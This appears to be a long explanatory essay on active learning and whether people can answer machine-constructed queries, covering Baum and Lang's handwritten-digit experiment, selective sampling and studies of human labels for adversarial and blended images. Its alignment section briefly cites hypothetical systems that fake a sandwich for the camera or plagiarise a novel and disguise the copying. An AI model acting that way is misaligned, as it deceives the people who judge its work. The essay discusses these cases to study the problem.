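# Can people answer the questions that machines construct to find out what they meant?

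## Why would a machine ask about inputs that nobody has seen?

In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the system chooses which examples a person labels. In ordinary supervised learning, the person labels a set of examples first, and the system then looks for a rule that reproduces those labels and also works on new inputs. Active learning usually aims to reduce the number of labels needed, because labeling can take a long time. According to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), marking the individual speech sounds in one minute of recorded speech can take nearly seven hours.

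A learner may also need to ask because the labels it has fit more than one rule, and calculation alone can't reveal which rule the person had in mind. The input that would settle this may not be in any existing dataset, but a program can construct it and ask the person about something nobody has seen before.

### Two rules that fit the same pictures

Suppose a program has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in its training pictures every waterbird appears in front of water and every landbird in front of land. A rule based on the bird and a rule based on the backdrop would both label all the pictures correctly. Researchers have turned this into a standard test, Waterbirds, and Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, used a version in which bird and backdrop always match. They also tested two widely used vision-language models (systems that learn from images paired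 with text), without training them on the task, on pictures that covered all four combinations of bird and backdrop equally. CLIP labelled 74.5% of the pictures correctly and SigLIP 2 labelled 72.4%, but each got only about 51% right in its worst combination. Zaazou and Thomas got above 90% in the worst combination by first training the image encoder on objects pasted onto many random backdrops. That remedy works because its designers knew beforehand that the backdrop should not count.

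Recognition software confused objects with their backgrounds before these models existed. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) describes software that found cows on alpine pastures but missed or mislabelled cows on a beach. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives the example of CLIP identifying a water ouzel, a bird of fast streams, from the surrounding water. But the same study traces most failures to confusion between similar classes, such as mistaking a jaguar for a cheetah, so a mistake doesn't prove that a model has learned the background.

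A picture of a waterbird on dry land separates the two rules, because they give it different labels. If a person labels it "waterbird", that eliminates the backdrop rule. But a third rule, which applies "waterbird" to any picture containing a waterbird or water, also fits that label. Ruling it out requires a picture of a landbird in front of water.

A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule that assigns an answer to every possible input. The *intended rule* is the one the person wants the system to follow, so far as there is one. A *disambiguation query* is a question whose answer differs between hypotheses that all fit the data so far, and the *oracle* is whoever or whatever answers it, usually a person here. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) presents a training method based on this idea, in which the program first learns several hypotheses that fit the same ambiguous data, then picks one using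 a few extra labels.

The standard terms for these questions come from Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether one input belongs to the concept, or which label it gets. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a rule for the whole concept and asks whether it is right, and if it isn't, the teacher gives an input on which it fails. Angluin's example is a learner who has to find out when one poker hand beats another. For a membership query, the learner shows a pair of twos and a pair of jacks and asks whether the first hand wins. For an equivalence query, the learner proposes that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value, and the teacher says no and offers the same two hands as a counterexample. Angluin doubted that a human expert could answer equivalence queries correctly, but thought it reasonable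 to ask an expert to classify cases that a program had generated. Angluin's one reservation was about X-rays of possible tumours, because a program might struggle to produce a complete simulated X-ray with just the features in question.

A learner can get the input for a membership query in two ways. In *pool-based selection*, it picks one from a stock of real, unlabelled examples. In *query synthesis*, it constructs the input, which may not resemble anything the person has seen. Constructed inputs are often *off-distribution*, meaning that the source of the training data rarely or never produces inputs like them.

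### What constructed questions save

The advantage of synthesizing inputs is easiest to see on a line. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the intended rule answers "yes" above some cut-off and "no" below it. The learner first asks about 0.5. If the answer is "yes", the cut-off is in the lower half, so the learner asks about 0.25 next; if the answer is "no", it asks about 0.75. Each answer halves the interval, so ten answers locate the cut-off to within 1/1024. With randomly drawn examples, the learner would need about a thousand labels for similar precision, because so few examples fall close to the cut-off. But the tenth question is about a point less than a thousandth away from the cut-off. A formal oracle can answer there as easily as anywhere else, while a person sorting shades of grey into light and dark would find it harder to answer so close to the cut-off.

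When inputs lie on a line, searching a large pool of existing inputs works just as well as constructing new ones. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes a learner that collects about 1/ε unlabelled inputs, where ε is the share of future inputs on which it may err, sorts them, and runs the same halving search over them. For an error of one in a thousand, it needs about a thousand unlabelled inputs and ten labels. The gaps between points in the pool do little harm because few future inputs will fall into them.

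In two dimensions the pool loses this advantage. A halfspace is everything on one side of a straight boundary, which in the plane is a line. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, compare how many labels each kind of learner needs to guarantee an error below ε, however the data are distributed. The number grows in proportion to 1/ε with a pool, but only in proportion to log(1/ε) with constructed inputs. The comparison assumes that the oracle never errs, that the intended rule is a halfspace, and that unlabelled inputs are readily available.

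A machine may ask about an input that nobody has seen because the answer can rule out many more possible rules than an answer about an existing data point. For example, if a thousand data points lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. If the intended rule is one of these lines, with "yes" for a single point, then each "no" about a data point rules out only that point, and in the worst case the learner has to ask about nearly all of them. It can instead ask about a place far outside the circle, due north. The "yes" side of the line extends outward without end, so it includes that place if the "yes" point is on the northern half of the circle and excludes it if the point is on the southern half. One answer removes about five hundred candidates, and about ten such answers find the point. This depends on the rule extending beyond the data. Wang and Dughmi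 note that constructed questions bring no such speed-up when the hypotheses are intervals on a line and the right one may cover just one point in a thousand.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, found a similar gap for Gaussian (bell-curve) data in many dimensions. When the boundary passes through the centre of the data, so that both labels are equally common, a pool is enough for the fast logarithmic rate. When one label may be rare, a pool gives no real improvement over labelling at random unless its size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is because in high dimensions almost any two random points lie at right angles to each other as seen from the centre, so finding one example of the rare class gives little help in finding the next. Constructed questions avoid this limit. The paper adds that, with a perfect oracle, a learner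 can find the rare class in a few questions by asking about points extremely far from the centre, but even a tiny amount of noise in the answers makes this strategy fail. That is discouraging for anyone who plans to use a human oracle, since people may well answer least reliably on the strangest inputs.

Constructed questions also cannot replace random examples from the data. In *On the Sample Complexity of PAC-Learning Using Random and Chosen Examples*, Eisenberg and Rivest (1990) studied *distribution-free* learning, in which the learner knows nothing about how future inputs are distributed but must still, with probability at least 1 − δ, reach an error below ε. They proved that letting the learner construct queries does not significantly reduce the number of random examples it needs to learn halfspaces, rectangles in the plane or even cut-offs on a line. It still needs on the order of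 (1/ε) ln(1/δ) examples, which is about three thousand, up to a constant factor, for an error of one in a thousand and 95% confidence.

Eisenberg (1992) gives the proof in a longer MIT report of the same title. For any learner that uses fewer examples, there is a second rule so close to the intended one that the learner will almost certainly never look at an input on which they differ. An adversary picks one such input and shifts a probability of ε onto it, so that it makes up one in a thousand future cases. The learner has a more than δ chance of never drawing that input, and its constructed questions do not reveal that the input has become important, so it cannot be right under both rules.

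The theorem is compatible with Wang and Dughmi's result because Eisenberg counts every example, whether the learner drew it or chose it, while Wang and Dughmi count only labels. Synthesis can therefore still reduce the number of answers the learner needs. The theorem's bound no longer applies if the learner knows that the distribution is "smooth", meaning that no tiny region holds much of the probability. In that case, Eisenberg and Rivest reduce the number of examples needed for cut-offs on a line to the order of log(1/ε).

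Freund, Seung and colleagues, in *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, describe a simple case in which a learner can ask the most informative questions and still fail to learn part of what it needs. The *information gain* of a question is the expected reduction, in bits, of the learner's uncertainty about the hypothesis. If hypotheses with a combined probability χ answer "yes" and the rest answer "no", a reliable answer gives −χ log₂ χ − (1 − χ) log₂ (1 − χ) bits, with a maximum of one bit when χ is one half. Suppose the learner has to find two separate cut-offs, and future inputs will test both equally often. It can keep halving the range that contains the first cut-off, gain a full bit from each answer, and never learn anything about the second. Freund and colleagues avoid this by drawing real inputs at random. For each input, they pick two hypotheses at random from those not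 yet ruled out, and ask about the input only if the two disagree on it.

Strange inputs matter much less when the answers come from an experiment. Settles describes a "robot scientist" that King and colleagues built to study yeast. The program chose a mutant strain and designed a growth medium, a laboratory robot ran the test, and the answer was whether the yeast grew. Materials cost a third as much as when the program ran the cheapest experiment available, and a hundredth as much as with random experiments. Yeast responds in some way to any mixture, but people may be unable to label an image. When Baum and Lang had a learner construct handwritten characters for people to label, Settles reports that many of the images contained no recognisable symbol.

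### Why alignment researchers want such questions

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists eight open problems. The first, "inductive ambiguity identification", is how to build a system that detects when its training data don't determine how to classify a new case, and that consults the user only when it has to. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk for a general audience, focuses on the same problem in its technical part.

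Taylor and colleagues use an old parable to illustrate the problem. The US army trains a neural network to distinguish Soviet from American tanks, and it does suspiciously well because all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. They also repeat a similar story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had a classifier for identifying kinds of bugs on microscope slides. It learned to tell them apart by the size of the air bubbles, which varied with the day someone made the slides. In the tank example, a better learner would detect that it had no images of American tanks in sunshine and ask the user to label one. It might synthesize the image or, as Taylor and colleagues think more realistic, pick one from a large set of unlabelled photographs. Once the user labels it as an American tank, the learner can rule out brightness as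 the way to tell the tanks apart.

A machine may need to construct an image because the pool holds only pictures of the past. In Taylor and colleagues' continuation of the story, the Soviets hear about the classifier and start disguising their tanks as American ones. The usual guarantees then no longer hold, because they assume that future data resemble the training data. Taylor and colleagues want guarantees strict enough for safety-critical systems, for example that a system makes no significant mistakes at all after a certain period. The best reason to construct the decisive case in advance is that a learner held to such a standard cannot always wait for it to turn up.

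KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, a framework that Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, is the closest thing to such a guarantee that the agenda describes. The learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and classifies an input only when all of them agree. When they disagree significantly, it outputs a special symbol, ⊥, and a human can then provide the correct label. The theory limits how often the learner can output ⊥, but efficient algorithms exist only for simple families of hypotheses, such as small finite sets.

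Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a correct hypothesis is among those the learner considers, and they propose research on relaxing that assumption. They say much less here about the human who provides the correct label. Labelling a bright photograph of an American tank is easy, but in general the scheme needs a person who recognises the input, knows the relevant facts, already wants something definite in that case, and reports it correctly. If the learner rules out hypotheses based on single labels, one wrong label will make it rule out the intended rule.

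The person answering also has limited patience. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares imagines a system that spends its second week asking about differences in elevation and doesn't ask whether brains are necessary until long after the programmers have lost interest. People obviously care more about whether human-shaped things have brains than about whether those things are on a mountain, but the system may not have learned this.

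*Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on Arbital, a website that explains alignment, describes a further difficulty. In its version of the parable, the sunny photographs are the ones with tanks. A human who saw the ambiguity might ask, "Which of these possible categories did you mean?" An ordinary active learner that had already settled on brightness could instead show the user fields of random pixels at intermediate levels of brightness, to find exactly where the boundary is. The user, who has no idea what is going on, marks them "not tanks", and the learner concludes that only very sunny pictures count. The user's answers are all true, but they make the wrong rule more precise. The learner should have compared different ideas of what the user meant before trying to find the exact boundary of any one of them.

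### Five ways a question can fail

A query is *answerable* when a person's answer reflects what they want and stays the same when the query is repeated or reworded. Disambiguation queries can fail to be answerable in five ways, and constructed ones are especially prone to these failures.

The input may be unrecognisable, as the pixel fields are. If a person sees no tank, bird or letter in it but labels it anyway, the label may reflect only that the picture looks odd.

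The input may be a *borderline case*, which the person perceives clearly but which the concept doesn't clearly include or exclude. Someone can closely examine a bird that feeds on the shore and nests in woodland and still not know whether "waterbird" covers it. A halving search moves toward such cases because each question is closer to the point where the answer changes.

The person may lack information they need to answer correctly. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that is supposed to put food in a room. It produces an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from where the camera and the human are, so the human confidently reports a sandwich. In another of their examples, a system that is supposed to write novels plagiarises one and disguises the copying so that a reader would notice it only by comparing the two books side by side.

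Even someone who recognises the input and knows all the facts may have no settled view. Should a system told to look after people also look after a living human body with no brain? A person who has never considered this may say yes today and no tomorrow if the question is reworded. The learner will treat either answer as evidence of the intended rule.

Finally, people may be unable to understand the outcome they are asked about. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers futures that look excellent on camera but are catastrophic. If the plan that leads to such a future is complicated enough, even a person given every detail of it could not work out what would happen.

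## What happened when people were asked to label constructed digits?

Eric Baum and Kevin Lang, of the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, made the best-known attempt to have people answer constructed questions. In 1990 they had an algorithm that learned very well when a computer program answered its questions. Two years later they reported that it had failed on handwritten digits when people answered instead. Much of the trouble comes from how the algorithm chooses its questions.

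### How Baum's algorithm chooses its questions

Baum designed the algorithm for a simple neural network. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. A layer of hidden units receives the input, and an output unit combines their results into a yes or no. Each hidden unit divides the space of possible inputs in two along a flat boundary, and the learner has to find these boundaries. Blum and Rivest had proved in 1988 that finding them from labelled examples alone is NP-hard, even with two hidden units, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. When the network gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell which hidden unit caused the error.

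*Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* (Baum and Lang, 1990) describes how a learner that can construct questions can find the hidden units' boundaries one at a time. The learner takes one example labelled "yes" and one labelled "no". Since the network gives them different outputs, at least one hidden unit must also respond to them differently, so that unit's boundary crosses the straight line between them. The learner finds the crossing point by asking about the midpoint and repeatedly halving the interval, as in the search for a cut-off.

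With n inputs, the learner needs n points on a boundary to fix it, so it nudges the first point slightly in n − 1 different directions and searches for the boundary again each time. It then solves n equations in n unknowns to get the hidden unit's weights. Other pairs of examples lead it to other hidden units, and once it has enough of them, it uses linear programming, a standard technique, to get the output unit's weights.

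On images, this search has to produce blends. The learner treats an image as a point whose coordinates are the brightness values of its pixels. If the "yes" example is a 5 and the "no" example is a 7, the midpoint is their pixel-by-pixel average, which is black where both digits have ink and grey where only one does. The next image is three parts of one digit to one part of the other, and later images approach the mixture at which the answer changes. The learner then searches for the remaining points near that mixture. An image of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 inputs, so at ten questions per point the learner would need about 2,560 answers to find one hidden unit, and all but the first ten would be about slight variations on the same mixture.

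### Success with a program as the oracle

Baum and Lang first tried to recover networks with randomly chosen weights, and the target network itself answered the questions. For a network with 200 inputs and 30 hidden units, their algorithm reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half. Backpropagation, the usual training method, adjusts all the weights little by little to reduce the error on a fixed set of examples. After 150 hours, it was stuck with networks that fitted only 90% of the training data. With 200 hidden units, Baum and Lang's algorithm found at least 197 of them in each of five trials and classified at least 98% of new inputs correctly.

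Baum's proof covers networks with at most four hidden units. In larger networks, several boundaries may cross the line between the same two examples, and the search can keep finding some of them but never the others. Baum and Lang's experiments suggested that this seldom matters in practice, because a boundary with few examples near it affects few future inputs.

Two of Baum and Lang's other tests bear more directly on human oracles. In one, the network had to learn *parity*: whether a string of 200 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The point halfway between two such strings contains halves, for which parity is undefined, so they extended the definition. In effect, they rounded the sum of the numbers to the nearest whole number and checked whether that was odd. After 30 minutes of computing, the algorithm had found 46 of the 200 boundaries and classified 99.7% of new strings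 correctly. The 46 were enough because random strings rarely contain far more or fewer than 100 ones.

The other test used 194 points on two interlocking spirals, and the learner had to tell which spiral a point belonged to. Here too, Baum and Lang had to assign the rest of the plane to one spiral or the other before the algorithm could ask about points there. The best version of the algorithm averaged 29 mistakes on 576 test points. Ten attempts with backpropagation all failed to fit even the training points.

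In both tests, the constructed inputs had no right answer under the original task, and the experimenters defined one. Nobody has done that for handwriting. People have learned to read the shapes that other people write, but that doesn't settle what to call a mixture of 55% of one digit and 45% of another.

### Two accounts of the failure with people

Baum had expected people to be able to answer the queries. The abstract of Baum's 1991 theory paper, *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries*, describes queries as apparently available in practice for most problems of interest, for example by asking a human expert. Lang and Baum then tried this with handwritten digits and titled their 1992 report *Query learning can work poorly when a human oracle is used*.

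Later authors disagree about what went wrong. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, write that the questions were too difficult for people to answer reliably. A typical one showed a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and the answers were very inconsistent. On their account, the images were borderline cases and such inconsistency is normal. They cite work in cognitive psychology which found that people are generally inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends.

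In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, published in the same volume of the same journal, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) describe a different problem. They write that many of the images contained no recognisable character and were artificial combinations without natural meaning. Settles gives the same account in the standard survey, but his wording is so close to theirs that it hardly counts as separate evidence. All three accounts are a few sentences long, and none gives a figure for how often people disagreed or specifies whether they disagreed with each other or with their own earlier answers.

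Inconsistent answers fit both accounts. Someone may label the same image differently on different days because it could be either a 5 or a 7, or because they see only a smudge but have to name a digit. An experimenter could distinguish the two accounts by showing each image twice and adding two possible answers, "this is not a digit" and "this could be either".

Both accounts may also be right about the same picture. A blend that is nine parts 7 still looks like a 7 with a faint shadow, and most people would probably label it without trouble. Near the middle, the search has put the image on the border between the two digits, and because it did so by mixing pixels, the image is also unlike anything a pen produces. Ordinary handwriting can be ambiguous too, since a carelessly written 7 with a curved foot can be hard to tell from a 5.

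Either way, a wrong answer causes an error in this algorithm that later answers can't correct. Suppose a person's answers would normally change from "5" to "7" 40% of the way along the line, but at the midpoint the person says "5" by mistake. The learner then searches only the second half, where the person answers "7" every time, and settles on 50%. If each of the 256 points is off by a different amount, the equations still have a solution, but the boundary they give may be far from any that the person's answers were following.

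The remedy depends on what was wrong with the images. If they showed no digit, the learner should ask about images that do. If they were borderline, more natural images will help only if the learner can also use a person's uncertainty. Angluin and colleagues responded to this problem by studying learners that accept "I don't know" as an answer.

### Asking only about real examples

Most of the field took the first course and chose questions from real data. Settles presents this practice as a response to problems like Lang and Baum's, but the idea is older than their failure. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner first published a method called *selective sampling* in 1990 and described it in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (1994). They were concerned that a learner that picks points freely may in effect assume a distribution of inputs very different from the real one. Freund and colleagues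 gave a similar reason in 1992, but did not add until their 1997 article that real examples might also avoid the trouble with unrecognisable characters.

In selective sampling, the learner draws unlabelled examples from the real source and asks about only those in the *region of uncertainty*, the set of inputs that would serve as disambiguation queries.

For a neural network this region is too complicated to calculate exactly, so Cohn and colleagues approximated it with two networks. They trained both on the same labelled examples, but also trained one to answer "yes" as rarely as possible and the other to do so as often as possible. They then requested labels for real examples on which the two disagreed. A simpler method, requesting labels wherever a single network's output is between a clear "yes" and a clear "no", could miss part of the concept. In one test the concept consisted of two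 separate triangles, and the first random examples missed one of them. The single network's output was unclear only around the edge of the other triangle, so ten rounds of questions refined that edge and never reached the missed triangle. The tank classifier fails in the same way when it requests labels for finer and finer levels of brightness.

Selective sampling reduced error, though sometimes only modestly. One task was to predict whether an electrical power system would be safe from overload. After 500 random examples, adding 2,000 chosen by selective sampling brought the error down to 4.21%, compared with 4.82% for the same number of random ones. The labels in this test came from equations, and those in the other two experiments came from a formula or a drawn shape, so none of the three tested whether people find the selected questions easier.

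*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed a closely related filter, which asks about the input on which a group of hypotheses, all consistent with the labels, disagrees most. Freund and colleagues analysed the version with two randomly chosen hypotheses, which asks about an input when they disagree. If a share χ of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by probability, labels an input "yes", the two disagree with probability 2χ(1 − χ). The learner therefore has a 50% chance of asking about an input that splits the hypotheses evenly, and a 2% chance of asking about one that splits them 99 to 1.

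Filtering questions instead of constructing them loses little information. For a cut-off on a line, a constructed question at the midpoint yields one bit and a question that passes the filter yields 0.84 bits on average, so twelve filtered questions are worth about ten constructed ones. Freund and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of rules, the error falls exponentially with the number of questions. However, the learner needs many unlabelled examples. In their model, the chance that the two hypotheses disagree equals the learner's expected error, so at an error of 1% it has to look through about a hundred examples to find one worth asking about. It stops after a long enough run of examples without disagreement. If it has asked twenty questions, that run is about a thousand examples for a target error of 1% and 95% reliability.

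Filtering deals with the first diagnosis, because an image drawn from real handwriting nearly always contains a character. Settles goes further and says that such questions are guaranteed to be sensible, but asking for a label may not be sensible even when the image is. As the remaining hypotheses come to agree on the clear cases, the examples they disagree on lie increasingly close to the boundary. When the examples are points on a line, the filtered questions cluster around the cut-off much as the constructed ones do. A learner that can already separate clear 5s from clear 7s will select the real digits that could be either, yet the proof of its efficiency assumes that every answer is correct. These hard questions are at least relevant, since similar scrawls will turn up again when the system is in use. But filtering cannot select a picture that the source never supplies, such as a waterbird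 on dry land.

### An experiment as the oracle

King and colleagues' robot scientist, which Settles describes as a promising exception, also constructed its own questions, but it got the answers from growth tests instead of a person. Its task was to work out metabolic pathways in baker's yeast, the chains of chemical reactions by which the cell makes what it needs. The program represented its hypotheses as logical rules and used them to design each test.

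Yeast either grows in the chosen mixture of nutrients or doesn't, even if no yeast cell has met that mixture before and no one has considered the case. Measurements can be wrong, and growth can be so weak that someone has to decide what counts, but the experimenters can repeat the test and set a threshold in advance. A blend of a 5 and a 7 has no correct label apart from how people classify it. If they have no consistent way of classifying it, more careful measurement will only record the inconsistency more precisely.

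## What do people see in images built to make models disagree?

The short accounts of Lang and Baum's experiment differ on whether their images showed no digit or something between two digits. Vision scientists have since shown people thousands of constructed images and published the answers in detail. To find out which neural network comes closest to human vision, they construct images that two networks label differently and see which network's label people agree with. Each image is a disambiguation query, with the two networks as the hypotheses.

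### Images made from noise

Programs that classify handwritten digits make so few mistakes that ordinary digits can hardly tell them apart. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, therefore constructed images that two such programs classify in clearly different ways. Ideally they would have chosen images by information gain, but this was too difficult to calculate for large networks, so they used a simpler score. Suppose an image x should make model A detect a 7 and model B detect a 3. Its score is

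c(x) = min{ p_A(7 | x), p_B(3 | x) },

where p_A(7 | x) is the probability, according to A, that x contains a 7. The score is high only if both probabilities are high. But people can see two digits in one picture, or none, and Golan and colleagues allowed the models to do the same. Model A might then detect a 3 as well as a 7, so they used a stricter score:

c(x) = min{ p_A(7 | x), 1 − p_A(3 | x), p_B(3 | x), 1 − p_B(7 | x) }.

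For example, if A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.1 to a 7, the score is 0.8.

The search begins with an image of random grey pixels. The program repeatedly calculates and applies changes to the pixels that raise the score, until the score stops rising. If the final score is below 0.85, the program tries again from new noise, up to five times in all. Golan and colleagues accepted images that scored at least 0.75. The procedure doesn't require the image to look like a digit.

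The study compared nine models. Six were *discriminative*, which means they had learned only to map images to labels. One of the six had also trained on pictures that were not digits, and two had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its answer when someone alters the pixels slightly. A seventh model tried to reconstruct the image as each digit in turn and measured the errors. The last two were *generative models*, which learn what the data look like. They estimate how likely the image would be as a 0, as a 1 and so on, and choose a digit accordingly. One did this by comparing pixels with stored examples, and the other, called Analysis by Synthesis, used a separate neural network for each digit.

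When both models in a pair were discriminative, the images were mostly meaningless to people, even though one model confidently detected a 7 and the other a 3. Training on non-digits did not prevent this. One kind of adversarial training left traces of digits in the images, and people tended to read them as the adversarially trained model did. When a discriminative model was paired with a generative or reconstructing one, the image was almost always a recognisable digit, and it was the digit that the second model detected.

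The likely reason is that a discriminative model needs only the features that separate one digit from another, so a few of them scattered over a noisy image can be enough. A generative model gives a high probability only to images that resemble the digits it has learned, so the search has to produce something that looks like a digit. Two models can therefore both work very well on real digits and still produce no question that a person can answer. Starting the search from a real digit doesn't solve this problem when both models are discriminative. People may still see the original digit, but they can't recognise anything in the changes that make the models disagree.

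Thirty people then rated 720 constructed images, 20 for each of the 36 pairs of models, along with 100 real digits. They rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten digits, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and could give high ratings to several digits or 0% to all of them. Analysis by Synthesis predicted their ratings best overall, although it did worse than the discriminative models on the real digits. An image rated 0% for every digit counts against both models in its pair, but a learner that assumes one of its hypotheses must be right cannot use that answer.

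The observers agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with them. Golan and colleagues correlated each observer's 8,200 ratings (ten for each of the 820 images) with the average ratings of the other 29. The mean of these correlations is the lower bound of the *noise ceiling*, because a perfect model of human vision should predict a person's ratings at least as well as other people's ratings do. All nine models fell significantly short of this bound. The ratings were therefore far from random, but a high noise ceiling doesn't prove that the observers recognised anything, since two people who rate every digit at 0% also agree.

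A follow-up used small colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats, horses and ships. Each of two groups of 30 people rated 420 constructed images and 60 real ones. A hybrid model that had learned both to label images and to estimate how likely they were predicted the ratings best. The generative model that compared pixels had done well on digits but did worst here, and people mostly couldn't see the category it detected. A generative model therefore makes questions recognisable only if it has learned the data well.

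In pilot runs of the follow-up, a minority of participants gave every category 0% whenever an image was not natural. Golan and colleagues considered this too cautious, so they told later participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, asked them to give at least 25% to anything an image reminded them of, and offered a five-dollar bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise. This helps in comparing models because it brings out faint resemblances. But a learner that gave the same instructions would discourage people from saying that an image shows none of the categories.

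### Does choosing a label show that someone recognises the image?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people can make sense of images that other researchers had described as totally unrecognisable. Many of these were *fooling images*, patterns that look meaningless to people but that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. In most of the experiments, participants had to guess which label a machine had given. When they chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's 74% of the time. When all 48 labels were on the screen, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. So did 90% of another group, who were simply asked "What is this?"

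The last two figures depend heavily on how one counts, as Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) showed in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*. Someone who guesses among 48 labels for 48 images will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted people as agreeing with the network if they matched it at least twice, and also counted half of those who matched it exactly once. Counted this way, 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the network. The average participant matched it on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half or more. Part of this agreement came from a few pictures that plainly showed the object, such as a chain-link fence.

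Dujmović and colleagues then changed the alternative labels. One image contained a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labelled it "volcano". They offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, since these can also have a glowing curve. When they chose alternatives this way for ten images, participants picked the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. With random alternatives for the same images, participants picked it 49.8% of the time.

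These results are easier to compare after correcting for guessing. If people either know the network's label or guess at random, the share of labels they know is (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance). This is crude, because people can also rule out some labels and guess among the rest, but it shows how much agreement depends on the choices people are given.

| Labels on offer | Experiment | Agreement | Chance | Share known, if the rest is guessing |
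|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label and a random one | Zhou and Firestone | 74% | 50% | 48% |
| Network's first and second choices | Zhou and Firestone | 62% | 50% | 23% |
| Network's label and three random ones | Dujmović and colleagues | 49.8% | 25% | 33% |
| Network's label and three competing ones | Dujmović and colleagues | 28.5% | 25% | 5% |
| All 48 labels | Zhou and Firestone | 10% | 2% | 8% |

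On other fooling images, participants agreed with the networks no more often than chance. These included one type of noise-like image that a network had labelled as digits, and new images resembling television static that Dujmović and colleagues had made to fool two well-known networks. Choosing images on which many networks agree did not help either. For 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled alike, two networks would agree more than 90% of the time, but a person and a network would agree only about 10% of the time when the other labels offered were competing ones.

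Zhou and Firestone accept that their participants probably did not truly recognise most of the images. They distinguish looking *like* something from looking *to be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, and people can choose sensibly between two labels without believing either. If a learner shows someone a golden blob and offers "bagel" and "baseball", most people will probably choose "bagel". They are right that the blob looks more like a bagel, but that doesn't mean they want the learner to count golden blobs as bagels. A forced choice always produces an answer, but the answer alone doesn't show whether the person recognised the image, noticed a colour or guessed.

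### Labels for blended photographs

Lang and Baum's participants had to name a single digit for each blend. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) used photographs and let people give graded answers. They were studying *mixup*, a training technique that blends two images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion. A blend of 75% dog photograph and 25% aeroplane photograph is therefore labelled 75% dog and 25% aeroplane. Collins and colleagues recruited 159 people to find out whether such labels match what people see.

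The largest group, 81 people, saw 2,070 blends. They knew which two categories each blend contained and estimated the proportions. The typical estimate for an even blend was close to 50%, but across the whole range the estimates followed an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. This fits earlier research on how people perceive categories, in which small changes matter more near a boundary. Estimates for individual images could be much further from the true proportions. On average, participants judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and one even blend of a car and a bird to be 87% car. An average over many pictures is therefore a poor guide to where a person would put the boundary between two particular ones.

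Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.79 when one photograph made up 90% of the blend, 0.72 at 75%, and 0.63 for even blends. People were also less confident when others had disagreed about what the original photographs showed.

Another 70 people saw blends of the same two photographs in different proportions and picked the one they thought others would see as half and half. Some moved through the blends in order, and others saw them all at once in random order. The average choice was again near the true middle. But for 101 of the 249 pairs of photographs, at least one way of asking gave a midpoint well away from an even blend, while all the ways of asking did so for only nine pairs. Different people used each method, so differences between them may explain part of this, but it suggests that many of the unusual midpoints would disappear if the question were asked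 differently.

The remaining eight participants could spread their probabilities over all ten categories, and some gave probability to categories that were in neither photograph. The other participants could not do this, because they were asked to estimate the ingredients of a known mixture, which had a correct answer even when the picture looked like nothing in particular.

Collins and colleagues also trained networks on the 2,070 blends using different sets of labels, then measured how far the networks' predictions on ordinary photographs were from people's. Lower scores are better. The mixup labels gave a score of 1.65. Replacing them with people's average estimates worsened the score to 1.78, but using the estimates together with people's confidence improved it to 1.48. A learner that records only the estimates would therefore lose the improvement that came from including confidence.

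### Recognisable images on the boundary

Recent studies construct images that people can usually recognise, because a generator trained on real images keeps the search close to realistic ones. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, made digits that either left one network undecided between two labels or led two networks to give different labels. They asked one set of participants "Is this image a digit?" for each of 20,000 constructed images, and trained another network to predict the answers. For the main experiment, they kept only images that this network predicted more than half of people would accept as digits.

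In the main experiment, 246 people gave 116,715 answers on 19,943 images, about six per image. On nearly 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers named one or both of the two digits the image was meant to lie between. People disagreed on more than half of the images, and took longer on those that caused more disagreement. They often split between 1 and 7 or between 4 and 9, but hardly ever between 7 and 8. These look like genuine borderline cases between digits that resemble each other in ordinary handwriting, so constructed questions need not be as unrecognisable as many of Lang and Baum's apparently were.

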